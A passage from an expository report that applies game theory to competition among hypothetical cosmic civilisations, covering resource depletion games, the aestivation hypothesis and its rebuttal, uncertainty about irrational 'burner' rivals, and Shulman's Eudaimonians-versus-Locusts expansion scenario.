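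Laboratory players also have less to lose than civilisations do. Most are students playing for small sums, often with money from the experimenters, and Sheremeta reports that people spend less when they have earned their budgets. In many experiments players get a new budget each round, so overspending in one round doesn't leave them poorer in the next, whereas a civilisation would not get back the resources it burned.

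The experiment by Duffy and colleagues comes closer to a long competition, because losing players could drop out for good. It involved 336 students, with four playing at a time for a shared prize of 100 and the rest waiting to enter. After each round, there was a 10% chance that a newcomer would replace one of the four. The newcomer replaced the player who had done worst in that round in half of the sessions, and a randomly chosen player in the other half.

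After the first three replacements, players in sessions with random replacement spent 27.7 on average, compared with an equilibrium of 18.75. Players who could be replaced for doing badly spent an average of 25.0, and their choices varied much less. Spending 25, a quarter of the prize, guarantees that a player will not fall behind the average of its rivals. Selection reduced the waste, but the survivors together still spent as much as the prize was worth.

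## Does it still pay to save resources for later?

A race for territory ends when one civilisation reaches it, but civilisations that share a stock of resources, such as a body of gas, could compete for billions of years over how fast to use it. Economists study this kind of competition with the cake-eating game, in which players draw on a stock that never grows and care only about what they take from it.

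### One cake and two eaters

Suppose a sole owner has a stock x, takes c this period and keeps x − c for the next. Its utility from taking c is ln c. Its discount factor is 0.8, so it values utility next period at 80% of utility this period.

To choose c, the owner needs to know what the remaining stock is worth. A stock that is 1% larger lets it take 1% more in every period. That adds about 0.01 to its utility each time, or 0.05 in total after discounting, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on add up to 5. The value of a stock x is therefore 5 ln x plus a constant, and the owner maximises

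ln c + 0.8 × 5 ln(x − c)

At the best c, using one more unit now is worth as much as saving it, so 1/c = 4/(x − c). This gives c = x/5, which means the owner uses 20% of the stock each period.

Now suppose two equal users take c1 and c2 at the same time, so that next period's stock is

x′ = x − c1 − c2

If each user expects the other to take a share k of the stock, it has the remaining 1 − k to divide between now and later. By the same reasoning, it takes a fifth of that now. So k = 0.2(1 − k), which means each user takes 16.7% of the stock per period and the two together take 33.3%. After ten periods, a sole owner would still have 10.7% of the original stock, while the two users together would have only 1.7%. Ten users would together take 71% of the stock each period (own calculation).

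The two users still consume the whole stock between them, but they consume it too early. Each is as badly off as if the two had lost 20% of the stock at the start and then shared the rest at the sole owner's pace (own calculation).

Masoudi and Santugini (2014), in *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand*, derive the same 16.7% from the "Great Fish War", a 1980 model by Levhari and Mirman in which two countries fish one sea. They then let the countries' demand grow at different rates. A country that expects its own demand to grow saves more, but its rival expects less to be left later and so takes more now. If one country's demand will double from the next period onwards, that country takes 9.1% today and the other takes 18.2% (own calculation).

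### Taking early to discourage others

Users also have a strategic reason to hurry. *Games and Resources* (Harstad and Liski 2013) compares users who fix their plans in advance with users who can see what others took earlier. When each further unit of depletion does more harm than the last, a user who takes a lot early leads the others to take less later. Everyone tries this, so everyone ends up worse off than with fixed plans. For the same reason, users build too much extraction machinery and invest too little in substitutes. The effect reverses if each further unit does less harm than the last, as may happen when a resource is already close to exhaustion, because a user who takes less early then leads the others to take less later.

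Private ownership removes the reason to use resources quickly. Saving therefore makes sense again once the borders have settled after a race for territory, at least for civilisations that can defend their borders. Harstad and Liski find that private owners may even extract resources too slowly, because scarcity raises the price, but this would matter little between civilisations too far apart to trade.

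Another way to restore ownership is to move the shared resource into private stores. *Common Property Resources* (1984) models oil firms whose holdings are connected underground, so a firm that leaves its oil in the ground may lose some of it to a rival. If two civilisations could each remove half of a shared body of gas and store it where the other couldn't reach it, each could use its half at the pace a sole owner would choose. Both would do better than in the cake-eating game as long as extraction and storage wasted less than about 20% of the gas (own calculation). But dividing the gas could itself become a contest like Wei Dai's.

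### When the other eater is a burner

Now replace the rival with a burner, which reacts to nobody, and suppose it destroys 10% of whatever the rational user leaves each period:

x′ = 0.9(x − c)

For the user, this is the same as owning a stock of resources that leaks. The user's response depends on σ, the elasticity of its marginal utility, which measures how quickly extra units lose value as consumption rises. If consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls by 29% when σ is 0.5, by half when σ is 1 (the logarithmic case), and by three-quarters when σ is 2.

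A unit saved becomes 0.9 units, and the user discounts their value by 0.8. At the best plan, moving a little consumption between periods gains nothing, so

c^(−σ) = 0.8 × 0.9 × c′^(−σ)

where c′ is next period's consumption. Consumption therefore changes by a factor of 0.72^(1/σ) each period. If the user always saves a fraction s of the stock, consumption also changes by a factor of 0.9s. Setting the two equal gives

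s = (0.8 × 0.9^(1−σ))^(1/σ)

The table compares this with what the user would do without the burner. The last column shows how much of the original stock the burner eventually destroys (own calculation).

| σ | Used each period without a burner | Used each period with a burner | Burner's share of the whole stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 42.4% | 12% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 5.7% | 62% |

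The burner has two opposite effects on saving. Each unit saved delivers 10% less, which makes saving less attractive. But the user will be 10% poorer next period, which makes each unit that arrives more valuable. If the user kept to its old plan, a unit next period would be worth 5% more at σ = 0.5, 11% more at σ = 1 and 23% more at σ = 2. Because each unit saved delivers only 0.9 times as much, the return on saving falls by 5% at σ = 0.5, stays the same at σ = 1 and rises by 11% at σ = 2.

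A user with σ = 2 therefore responds to destruction by saving more, which leaves more for the burner to destroy. The burner destroys 62% of the stock, compared with 46% if the user had kept using 10.6% each period. The user accepts the extra loss because running very short later would hurt it even more.

Every user would use up the stock faster if the burner, instead of destroying 10% each period, had a 10% chance of destroying everything. The user would then have a 90% chance of having anything left next period, which lowers its effective discount factor to 0.72. It would use 48% of the stock each period at σ = 0.5, 28% at σ = 1 and 15% at σ = 2 (own calculation). Both burners destroy the same amount on average, but a user with σ = 2 slows its use in response to the steady loss and speeds it up in response to the risk of losing everything.

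A satiable user cannot adjust its consumption up or down. If it needs 1% of the original stock each period, the stock lasts 100 periods. If it shares the stock with the 10% burner, the stock lasts only 23 (own calculation). Such a user would gain a great deal from a private store.

### What economists have proved

All these users discount the future. At σ = 0.5, a civilisation that valued every period equally would have no best plan, even if it owned the stock outright, because spreading the stock over more periods would always give more utility. Spreading it over 100 periods gives ten times the utility of using it all at once, and spreading it over 10,000 gives a hundred times.

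Mitra and Sorger (2014), in *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players*, prove that competition can remove this problem. If m users share the stock and none discounts the future, an equilibrium exists when σ is below (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two users and 0.9 for ten. Nobody can spread the stock too thinly, because the others take from whatever anyone leaves. Competition also uses up the stock quickly. Two users with σ = 1/3 each take 38% of the stock per period, so together they use 76% of it, although neither is impatient (own calculation).

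The proof assumes that the stock never grows, that users live forever, and that each takes a fixed share of the current stock whatever happened before. It also covers only σ below 1, so it does not apply to the logarithmic case or to σ = 2. The treatment of time also matters. Mitra and Sorger point out that Clemhout and Wan, who let users extract continuously and discount the future, needed σ above (m − 1)/m for an equilibrium. Relying on either threshold for real civilisations would be unwise.

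Mitra and Sorger also show that when two users of a shared stock differ only in how much they discount the future, the less patient one takes more in every period. For example, with logarithmic utility and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.8, the more patient user takes 4% of the stock each period and the other takes 19%. The more patient user ends up with about 17% of the total (own calculation).

Users could do better by agreeing to save. In *Cooperation in a resource extraction game*, Stähler and Wagner (1998) find that cooperation among N users of an exhaustible stock is stable against a single defector if σ is above (N − 1)/N, whatever the discount factor. They note that the game can last arbitrarily long only if the utility function meets certain conditions at very low levels of extraction.

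The same threshold appears in a simple case, worked out for this report, in which a defector takes everything the others leave and nothing remains afterwards. Suppose two users have a discount factor of 0.8 and cooperate by sharing what a sole owner would take. At σ = 0.5, each user's discounted square roots of consumption add up to 1.18 if it cooperates and 0.91 if it defects. At σ = 0.2, where users lose little by bunching their consumption together, cooperating is worth 0.62 and defecting 0.72. More patient users might still cooperate at σ = 0.2, but above the threshold cooperation is stable however patient the users are. Stability only means that a lone defector would lose, so it does not guarantee that users will start to cooperate. The threat of losing the stock also would not deter a burner.

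Some stocks collapse if users take too much. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026) models a resource that is destroyed once total extraction passes a threshold, leaving everyone with nothing. Collapse is an equilibrium when no user could prevent it alone. Suppose the threshold is 60% and three users each take 35%. If one stops, the other two still take 70%, so the user that stopped gains nothing. A burner that passed the threshold by itself would make everyone else's restraint useless.

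### Waiting for a colder universe

In the games so far, a saved unit is worth no more later than it is now. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that it could be worth about 10³⁰ times more later. They suggest that the sky looks empty because early civilisations expanded, secured their resources and then went dormant to wait for a colder universe. They call this aestivation, the biological term for sleeping through a hot season.

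The argument starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least

kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, so that it could retrace every step from its output back to its input. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way, although his method may need about as much memory as the computation has steps. As *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) notes, most computers today are still highly irreversible. Even a perfectly designed reversible computer would sometimes make physical errors, and it would have to erase bits to correct them.

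If the computer sends its waste heat into space, T depends on the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now at about 3 kelvin (three degrees above absolute zero) and cools as the universe expands. After about 1.4 trillion years, it will reach a minimum of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by faint radiation from the cosmic horizon. Each joule could then power about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth, used then, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could if used now.

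The practical gain would be much smaller. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a more realistic civilisation would run at about that temperature, which the cosmic background will reach in around 270 billion years. At that temperature, the multiplier is about 300 million rather than 10³⁰ (own calculation).

Even then, the civilisation should compute slowly, because its waste heat warms it. In the model, using energy 10,000 times more slowly yields ten times as much computation from the same supply.

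Waiting suits a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible and doesn't care when it happens. The burner calculation shows why other civilisations might not wait. A stock that becomes more productive over time is equivalent to one with a negative leak rate. A user with logarithmic utility in each period would therefore save no more than if productivity stayed constant, and one with σ = 2 would save less (own calculation).

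Discounting matters even more. On the paper's timetable, the number of erasures a joule can power grows by about 5% to 7.5% every billion years. A civilisation that discounted the future by even one part in ten billion a year would prefer to start now (own calculation). Sandberg and colleagues answer that a dormant civilisation would not experience the wait, so it might discount only the time it spends awake.

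A commenter on the forum discussion *In physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy* objects that the universe might tear itself apart in about 20 billion years, and that a civilisation may need the results of its computation early to influence what happens. If the universe ended then, waiting until just before the end would allow only about three or four times as much computation (own calculation). The need for early results is a reason to use some resources now, but not necessarily most of them.

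### Guarding the stock while asleep

A sleeper must still own its resources when it wakes. By the same growth figures, it gains nothing from waiting if thieves, burners or leaks take more than about 5% to 7% of its stock every billion years (own calculation). Natural losses need not be that large. Stars turn so little of their mass into light that sleepers would not have to extinguish them, as Sandberg and colleagues point out.

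Rivals are a bigger problem. Sandberg and colleagues admit that even if waiting is rational for every civilisation, some may not be rational, and a single unusual one could start early. They suggest that sleepers would leave automatic systems running to stop invaders and young civilisations from using up the stock, perhaps by preventing them from launching self-copying probes. These systems would also have to stop the sleepers' own members from waking early, since a civilisation that cannot control its factions still faces the cake-eating game. Spare copies could replace any systems that failed.

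Defenders would have far more equipment at home than attackers could easily bring. But attackers could gather forces from across their own territory against one point, and the forces available would grow with the square of the time spent gathering them. Sandberg and colleagues leave open which advantage would be greater.

Two mature civilisations that meet are expected to be about equally strong. They could fight, keep a border, or merge if their goals were compatible. In Sandberg's model of the race, a credible threat to destroy the stock before an invader can take it protects settled systems. The same threat should deter a rational invader that only wants resources, but a burner would lose nothing if its victim carried out the threat. Over longer periods, cosmic expansion would carry the two civilisations' clusters of galaxies too far apart for either to invade the other.

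### Why the gain may be an illusion

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is currently nothing to gain by waiting. They say Sandberg and colleagues measured the wrong resource. Erasure uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the maximum possible for its energy, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

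The 10³⁰ multiplier follows only if waste entropy has to go into the background radiation, and today's universe has many other places to put it. Suppose a civilisation has a rock at 300 kelvin and an identical one at 100. An engine that runs on the heat flowing between them can power a device that erases bits and puts the entropy into the colder rock. When both rocks reach 200 kelvin, their negentropy is gone. The number of bits erased is the same whether the sky is at 3 kelvin or near absolute zero, so the civilisation might as well erase them now.

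In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson gives a raised weight, a charged battery and a tank of petrol as examples of the resources in dispute. If Bennett and colleagues are right, a battery can power the erasure of as many bits today as it could at any later time.

Sandberg and colleagues also argue that cooling a computer below its surroundings wastes energy. The reply is that an ideal machine could recover the negentropy used for cooling when the computer warmed up again, so cooling need not waste anything. A civilisation that wanted a cold computer might therefore not have to wait for the universe to cool.

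The original paper contained no complete model, so Bennett and colleagues had to build one. Sandberg agreed that they had summarised the argument fairly, but he and his co-authors did not endorse the model. The reply looks stronger on the basic physics, because the original multiplier depends on treating all of a stock's energy as available for work and ignoring the stock's capacity to absorb entropy.

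### What is left to wait for

Waiting could still pay at the very end. Once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought all of it to the same temperature, only the difference between that matter and the background remains to exploit. If the matter is at temperature T_R and the background at T, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

If the matter is twice as warm as the background, this is 0.31. If the civilisation waits until the matter is a thousand times as warm as the background, this rises to 992, or about 3,200 times as much (own calculation). A civilisation that instead used each small temperature difference as it appeared would gain almost nothing more from the cooling.

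Even at that point, Bennett and colleagues see a way to avoid waiting. The civilisation could build a large insulated container, trap some background radiation inside, and use it as a separate cold store for its entropy, repeating this for as long as it could find matter for more containers. In a competitive setting, that gives civilisations a reason to seize even cold, inert matter that would otherwise be useless to them. The researchers caution that radiation thins out as space expands, insulation has limits, and a realistic cosmological model might remove the late bonus.

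They also raise the possibility that an advanced civilisation could convert most of its matter into something like dark matter, which would preserve nearly all of the matter's negentropy until it was needed. Nobody knows whether this is possible. If it is, saved resources would be safer from natural losses, but not from rivals who could reach them.

The most robust reason to save is that computing in a hurry uses more negentropy. Bennett and colleagues point out that running a computation at a finite speed creates a kind of friction, which uses less negentropy per step the slower the computer runs. But errors accumulate with time, so the negentropy used per step because of errors rises as the computer slows. At the best speed, the two amounts are equal. A civilisation that ran ten times faster than that, because it expected a rival to take whatever it had not yet used, would need about five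 times as much negentropy for each step (own calculation).

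## What if nobody can tell who is rational?

The contests so far assume that each civilisation knows what kind of rival it faces. But a civilisation might see a fleet leaving a distant galaxy without knowing whether a rational civilisation, a locust or a burner sent it. In Wei Dai's contest, this doubt barely changes what a rational player spends. But where restraint works only if every civilisation holds back, a small chance of meeting a burner can make every rational civilisation grab what it can.

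### Games with hidden types

Game theorists handle this kind of doubt with a method from *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players* (Harsanyi, 1967). Each player has a type, which *Bayesian Games* (Endriss, 2024) defines as all of that player's private information. Players know their own types but can only assign probabilities to everyone else's. In equilibrium, each type's strategy is the best reply on average, given those probabilities. A burner can be included as a type whose strategy never changes.

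Civilisations can revise their estimates of one another's types by watching how others behave, but the fiercer the race, the less they learn this way. Suppose 1% of civilisations are burners, which always send fast fleets. If only 10% of rational civilisations send them too, seeing a fast fleet raises the probability that its sender is a burner from 1% to 9%. If 90% of rational civilisations send them, because the race gives them little choice, the probability rises only to 1.1% (own calculation).

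Distance makes it even harder to learn whether a rival is rational. If we ignore cosmic expansion, a civilisation sees a rival a billion light years away as it was a billion years ago, and would have to wait two billion years for the answer to a question. By then, any fast ships the rival had already launched would have arrived. Some kinds of incoherence also take several observations to detect. For example, an observer would have to see at least three choices to discover circular preferences.

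Messages might not help either. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) questions whether anyone could translate an alien language. Two civilisations might never manage it without a shared setting where they could learn how the other communicates.

### When doubt hardly matters

Suppose each player in Wei Dai's contest thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is a burner that will spend its entire half galaxy. Otherwise, the rival is rational and has the same doubt. If rational players spend c, one more unit of spending wins, on average,

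0.8 × 1/(4c) + 0.2 × 0.5/(c + 0.5)²

units of galaxy. Setting this equal to 1 gives c of about 0.244, compared with 0.25 when both players are known to be rational. Even a player who was certain of facing the burner would spend 0.207. If the rival does turn out to be a burner, knowing this in advance would have gained the rational player less than 0.002 galaxies (own calculation).

In other games, rational players fully offset the burners by fighting less often. Suppose two civilisations play a game of chicken over a border system, in which each can fight or back down. If both fight, each gets 0, and if both back down, each gets 3. If only one fights, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each fights half the time. If 20% of civilisations are burners that always fight, the rational ones fight only 37.5% of the time, so the chance of meeting a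 fighter is still one half (own calculation).

### When a few possible burners end restraint

Doubt matters much more when being the only one to hold back is the worst outcome. The table shows an invented example of such a game.

| A civilisation's choice | Payoff if all others restrain themselves | Payoff if at least one other grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Grabbing | 3 | 2 |

Without burners, the game has two equilibria in which everyone makes the same choice. Each civilisation gets 4 if all restrain themselves and 2 if all grab, and in both cases nobody gains by switching alone. Economists call this game a stag hunt. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* treats it as a model of conflict caused by lack of trust.

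Suppose that rational civilisations restrain themselves and burners always grab. If q is the chance that at least one rival is a burner, restraint yields 4(1 − q) on average, and grabbing yields 3(1 − q) + 2q. Restraint is better only if q is below one third.

If each rival independently has a 1% chance of being a burner, the chance q that at least one of them is a burner is 33.1% with 40 rivals and 33.8% with 41. Rational civilisations therefore stop showing restraint when the 41st rival is added. A restrained civilisation could expect a payoff of 2.68 with 40 rivals, but with 41 every rational civilisation grabs and gets 2, even though there is a 66% chance that none of its rivals is a burner (own calculation).

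| Chance that each rival is a burner | Number of rivals that ends restraint |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 |
| 5% | 8 |
| 1% | 41 |
| 0.1% | 406 |

These numbers depend heavily on how badly a restrained civilisation does when someone else grabs. If it got 1.5 instead of 0, perhaps because it could still defend most of its resources, restraint would remain the better choice until q reached two thirds. At 1% per rival, that would take 110 rivals (own calculation).

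They also assume that rivals become burners independently. If a single cause had a 1% chance of making all of them burners and otherwise made none of them burners, q would stay at 1% however many rivals there were.

Not every burner threatens everyone, either. If only a civilisation's dozen nearest neighbours could hurt it, q would be about 11%, and restraint would still be best (own calculation). But distant burners would also matter in the "deadly probes" scenario, where self-copying machines destroy other civilisations. *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013), a poster for the National Astronomy Meeting, analysed that scenario with game theory. With the payoffs in the table above and a thousand civilisations able to release such machines, restraint would be best only if each had less than about a 0.04% chance of doing so (own calculation).

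### How a small doubt can spread

The burner example has only two types of civilisation, and the rational ones ignore the burners while they are rare enough. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show that doubt can be much more damaging when players differ by degrees. In their model, two players decide simultaneously whether to arm. Nearly every type of player would prefer that neither did, but would rather arm than be unarmed against an armed opponent.

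Suppose the loss from arming varies evenly from 0 to 8 between civilisations, and each knows only its own. Being the only one unarmed means a loss of 10, and being the only one armed brings a gain of 0.08 before the loss from arming is subtracted. The 1% of civilisations that would lose less than 0.08 by arming will always arm. Since any civilisation might face one of these, those that would lose up to 0.18 should arm too, which raises the share that arm to 2.2%. Arming is then worthwhile for those that would lose up to 0.30, and the share rises to 3.8%. After 14 steps of this reasoning, every civilisation arms, although 99% of them would have preferred that nobody did (own calculation).

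The spread does not depend on how small the always-arming group is. Baliga and Sjöström prove that it reaches everyone if

F(c) ≥ c/d

for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of players whose costs are at most c, and d is the loss from being caught unarmed. This requires enough players at every level of reluctance to carry the fear from one level to the next. If 99% of civilisations had costs between 7 and 8, the fear would stop at once, because a civilisation with a cost of 7 would arm only if it thought its rival had about a 70% chance of arming (own calculation).

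Baliga and Sjöström also found that talking first, even with non-binding messages, can lower the probability of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero if the players who always arm are rare enough. In their equilibrium, moderately tough players send a hostile message, because they care most about matching what the other player does. The most peaceful and the most aggressive players both send friendly messages. Because the moderately tough players are not in the friendly group, fear can't spread from its few aggressive members to its many peaceful ones.

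This works only if the messages arrive before anyone acts and the other side understands them. Civilisations a billion light years apart would have to wait a billion years before acting.

### A simulation of fear

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis were concerned with what political theorists call a Hobbesian trap, in which one side attacks because it fears that the other will attack first. Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated this trap with two civilisations in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*.

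Each civilisation has a technology level between 0 and 1, which grows along an S-shaped curve and determines how far it can see and strike. At each step, one randomly chosen civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys a weaker target within reach, and the target then starts again from age zero. Hiding makes a civilisation look less advanced. Being destroyed counts as −1. Attacking has its own value, which mainly represents moral reluctance. It is 0 for "selfish" civilisations and −0.1 for "weakly universalist" ones, which would rather not destroy others. The attacker gains no resources.

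Kuusela and Roy simulate civilisations with nested beliefs, meaning beliefs about what the other side believes. At level 0, a civilisation acts at random. At level 1, it assumes that its rival is at level 0, and so treats it as incoherent. At level 2, the highest level in the simulation, it assumes that its rival is at level 1, and so treats it as rational but short-sighted. It therefore considers both the state of the universe and what its rival thinks about that state. Each civilisation chooses by sampling many possible futures and updating its beliefs from noisy observations.

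Kuusela and Roy varied the value of attacking from −0.2 to 0.1. Civilisations rarely attacked when this value was negative. When it was positive, about half of all actions were attacks, because the stronger civilisation usually attacked on its turn and the weaker one could not reach it. At exactly zero, about a quarter of actions were attacks. Kuusela and Roy think a weapon would use a negligible amount of material, but this sharp change suggests that even a small amount could matter a great deal.

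They then examined a strong civilisation that might soon be overtaken by a weaker one. The table shows how often the strong one attacked.

| Type of civilisation | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | Always | Always |
| Both weakly universalist, with no doubt about it | More often the surer it was of being overtaken | Never |
| Both weakly universalist, but each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is selfish | Not tested | Up to about 23% |

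In the middle row, a level-1 civilisation attacks because a rival that acts at random might destroy it. A level-2 civilisation realises that a weakly universalist rival would gain nothing by attacking once it was ahead. So deeper reasoning prevents attacks when both sides know each other's values, but some of those attacks return when they are unsure.

The evidence for that last effect is limited. When a strong civilisation was unsure of its rival's values, it attacked in 14% to 23% of trials if it thought there was at least a 75% chance of being overtaken, and never if it thought the chance was below 50%. The margins of error were nearly 25 percentage points. Doubt had a clearer effect on the weaker civilisation, which hid in 31% to 50% of trials, compared with at most 8% when it knew its rival's values. The margins of error there were 17 to 21 points.

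Kuusela and Roy assume that civilisations are rational and so don't attack out of revenge. In the experiment with doubt, the two possible types differ only in how much they mind attacking, and neither is a burner. At level 1, even a weakly universalist civilisation sometimes strikes first, which is the closest the simulation comes to a fear of burners.

The simulation also leaves out light delay. A strike launched at 99% of light speed from a billion light years away would arrive about two billion years after the light that prompted it left the target (own calculation). Kuusela and Roy cite Janne Korhonen's argument that the uncertainty caused by such delays would deter attacks, because the target might have become stronger than the attacker, survivors might retaliate, and other civilisations might notice. Their results therefore apply better to neighbours a few light years apart.

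### Would more civilisations make attacks less likely?

The simulation has only two civilisations, so there are no onlookers. *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) argues that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen. Some mechanism might then prevent civilisations from attacking one another, and if both sides expected this, they would avoid the trap.

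The 41-rival calculation suggests the opposite, because every extra rival might be a burner. Deterrence works only on attackers that respond to others, so which effect is stronger depends on whether onlookers can stop an attacker or only deter it.

*A Game of Active Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2012) considers whether we should announce ourselves to civilisations that may be friendly or belligerent. It recommends sending messages only occasionally, with a frequency roughly inversely proportional to the risk, so if the risk doubled, we would send about half as many. The recommended frequency can be extremely small, but there are so many stars that the analysis still favours sending some.

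### Can a small chance of irrationality help?

Doubt has mostly made matters worse so far, but *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) describes a case where it helps. Two players meet for a known number of rounds, and in each round both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and the other player gets −1.

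If two players are known to be rational, both defect in every round. They defect in the last round because nothing comes after it. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that one player can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. If that player is in fact rational, it has reason to imitate tit-for-tat. Defecting with 1,000 rounds left would gain it at most 1.5 and reveal that it is rational, after which both players would defect. Imitation is worth at least 4.48 (own calculation from the bounds in the proof). The other player also has reason to cooperate, even though it is probably facing an imitator.

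If a is the payoff for defecting alone, b the payoff for cooperating alone, and q the chance of tit-for-tat, a rational player is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than

(2a − 4b + 2q)/q

rounds remain. In the example, this is 702 rounds. The number does not depend on how long the game is, so in a game of a million rounds, the imitation lasts for more than 99.9% of them. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last even longer.

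The doubt can also be about what the other player knows. Suppose the second player knows that the first is rational, but the first isn't sure that the second knows. The first may then keep up the imitation, and the second may pretend to be fooled because cooperation benefits it too. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory in experiments, and it appeared to predict behaviour well.

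### What if civilisations meet only once?

The benefit disappears if this game has only one round. A player that defects scores 1.5 instead of 1 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector, so a rational player defects whatever it believes about its rival. With two rounds, a rational player who might be mistaken for tit-for-tat still defects in both. Its rival cooperates in the first round only if it thinks the chance that it is facing tit-for-tat is above one half (own calculation).

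Civilisations a billion light years apart are not much better off. Cosmic expansion would let signals cross between them only about 16 times in succession, so they could play only about that many rounds in which each responds to the other's last move. With so few rounds, the formula guarantees imitation at the start only if the chance of tit-for-tat is above 50%. Colonies ten light years apart could play 703 rounds in about 7,000 years, so even a 1% chance of tit-for-tat could matter to them (own calculation).

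Distant civilisations might also be unsure how many rounds they will have, since they could be wrong about how the universe will expand. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that very slight doubt about the number of rounds can make cooperation possible, even between rational players. But this doesn't help if both civilisations know that they will meet only once.

The harmful kind of doubt can do damage even when players choose only once, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where a tiny share of players who always arm is enough to make all the others arm. In the restraint game with one rival, a chance of more than one third that the rival is a burner rules out restraint. Ruling out grabbing would take a chance of more than two thirds that the rival always restrains itself (own calculation).

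A civilisation that meets many rivals once each might still build a reputation, if later rivals can see how it treated earlier ones. Light from those encounters would reach the later rivals before the civilisation's ships did. But if it expects to reach a last unclaimed region and meet nobody afterwards, a good reputation would not benefit it there.

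## Do insatiable civilisations crowd out satiable ones?

The games so far assume a fixed mix of civilisations. Over billions of years that mix could change, because civilisations that take more territory have more descendants. Satiable civilisations might end up with almost none of the universe even if they never lose a fight. How small their share becomes depends on how much faster insatiable civilisations spread, and on whether anyone can take settled territory.

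### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that began expanding into an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were bound to win almost everything, nobody could do much to prevent an enormous loss. But if the two civilisations split the universe evenly and wasted none of it, the result would be half as good as a universe that belonged entirely to the Eudaimonians.

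Shulman expected something close to an even split. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the farthest galaxies, and only then start using resources to support happy lives. Their probes need a few extra instructions, perhaps a billionth of the data they already carry, or just an order to obey later messages from home. Since engines and shielding weigh far more than data storage, he suggested the extra data might slow the probes by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a delay of about four days.

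His argument requires the reachable universe to be finite. In infinite space, the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one, however small the difference in speed. The table shows when this happens if the two start 10 light years apart, expand for 10 billion light years, and keep whatever they reach first (own calculation).

| Slower side's handicap | How far behind it ends up (light years) | Its share of the territory |
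|---|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | 0.01 | almost 50% |
| 1 part in 10 billion | 1 | 46% |
| 1 part in a billion | 10 | 12.5% |
| 1 part in 100 million | 100 | 0.01% |

The slower civilisation is at a serious disadvantage once it lags by the distance that initially separated the two, so small differences in speed matter most between close neighbours. Shulman's guess of a trillionth is small enough to avoid this, but not by an enormous margin.

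Chance makes a slight delay less risky. Shulman pointed out that collisions and the uneven spacing of stars would far outweigh such tiny differences. If the gap between the two sides' arrival times at each galaxy varied at random by about a thousand years, a side that was ten years behind on average would still win 49.6% of the galaxies (own calculation).

Hanson agreed that settlers could keep a large share if they competed as hard as anyone else and used an oasis only after it had fallen far behind the front. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

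### When Locusts burn what they win

Another possible advantage for the Locusts is that they would burn whatever is left behind their frontier for even the smallest gain in speed. Shulman's examples include dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that could help guide the colonists at the front. The Eudaimonians would match any effort that gained more resources than it used, and would stop as unclaimed territory ran out.

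How much Locusts gain by outspending rational players depends on r, the exponent that measures how strongly extra spending affects a player's share. Suppose two players with half a galaxy each compete for ten more galaxies, one at a time. A rational player treats each round as the only one, while a Locust spends everything it holds in every round. The table shows what they hold at the end (own calculation).

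| Players | Final holdings in galaxies, r = 1 | Final holdings in galaxies, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Two rational players | 3.0 each | 5.5 each |
| A rational player and a locust | 0.62 and 1.0 | 5.3 and 0.51 |
| Two locusts | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

At r = 1, the locust takes 94% of the new territory from its rational neighbour. At r = 0.01, it takes only 51%, so Shulman's even split is about right, although the locust still burns its own half.

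Even at r = 1, locusts do not end up richer overall. A rational player does better than a locust would in its place, whether its neighbour is rational (3.0 against 1.0) or a locust (0.62 against 0.5). Locusts crowd out the civilisations next to them but gain little from it. If rational civilisations elsewhere have time to grow before the locusts reach them, both types can last.

### Who cannot follow the plan

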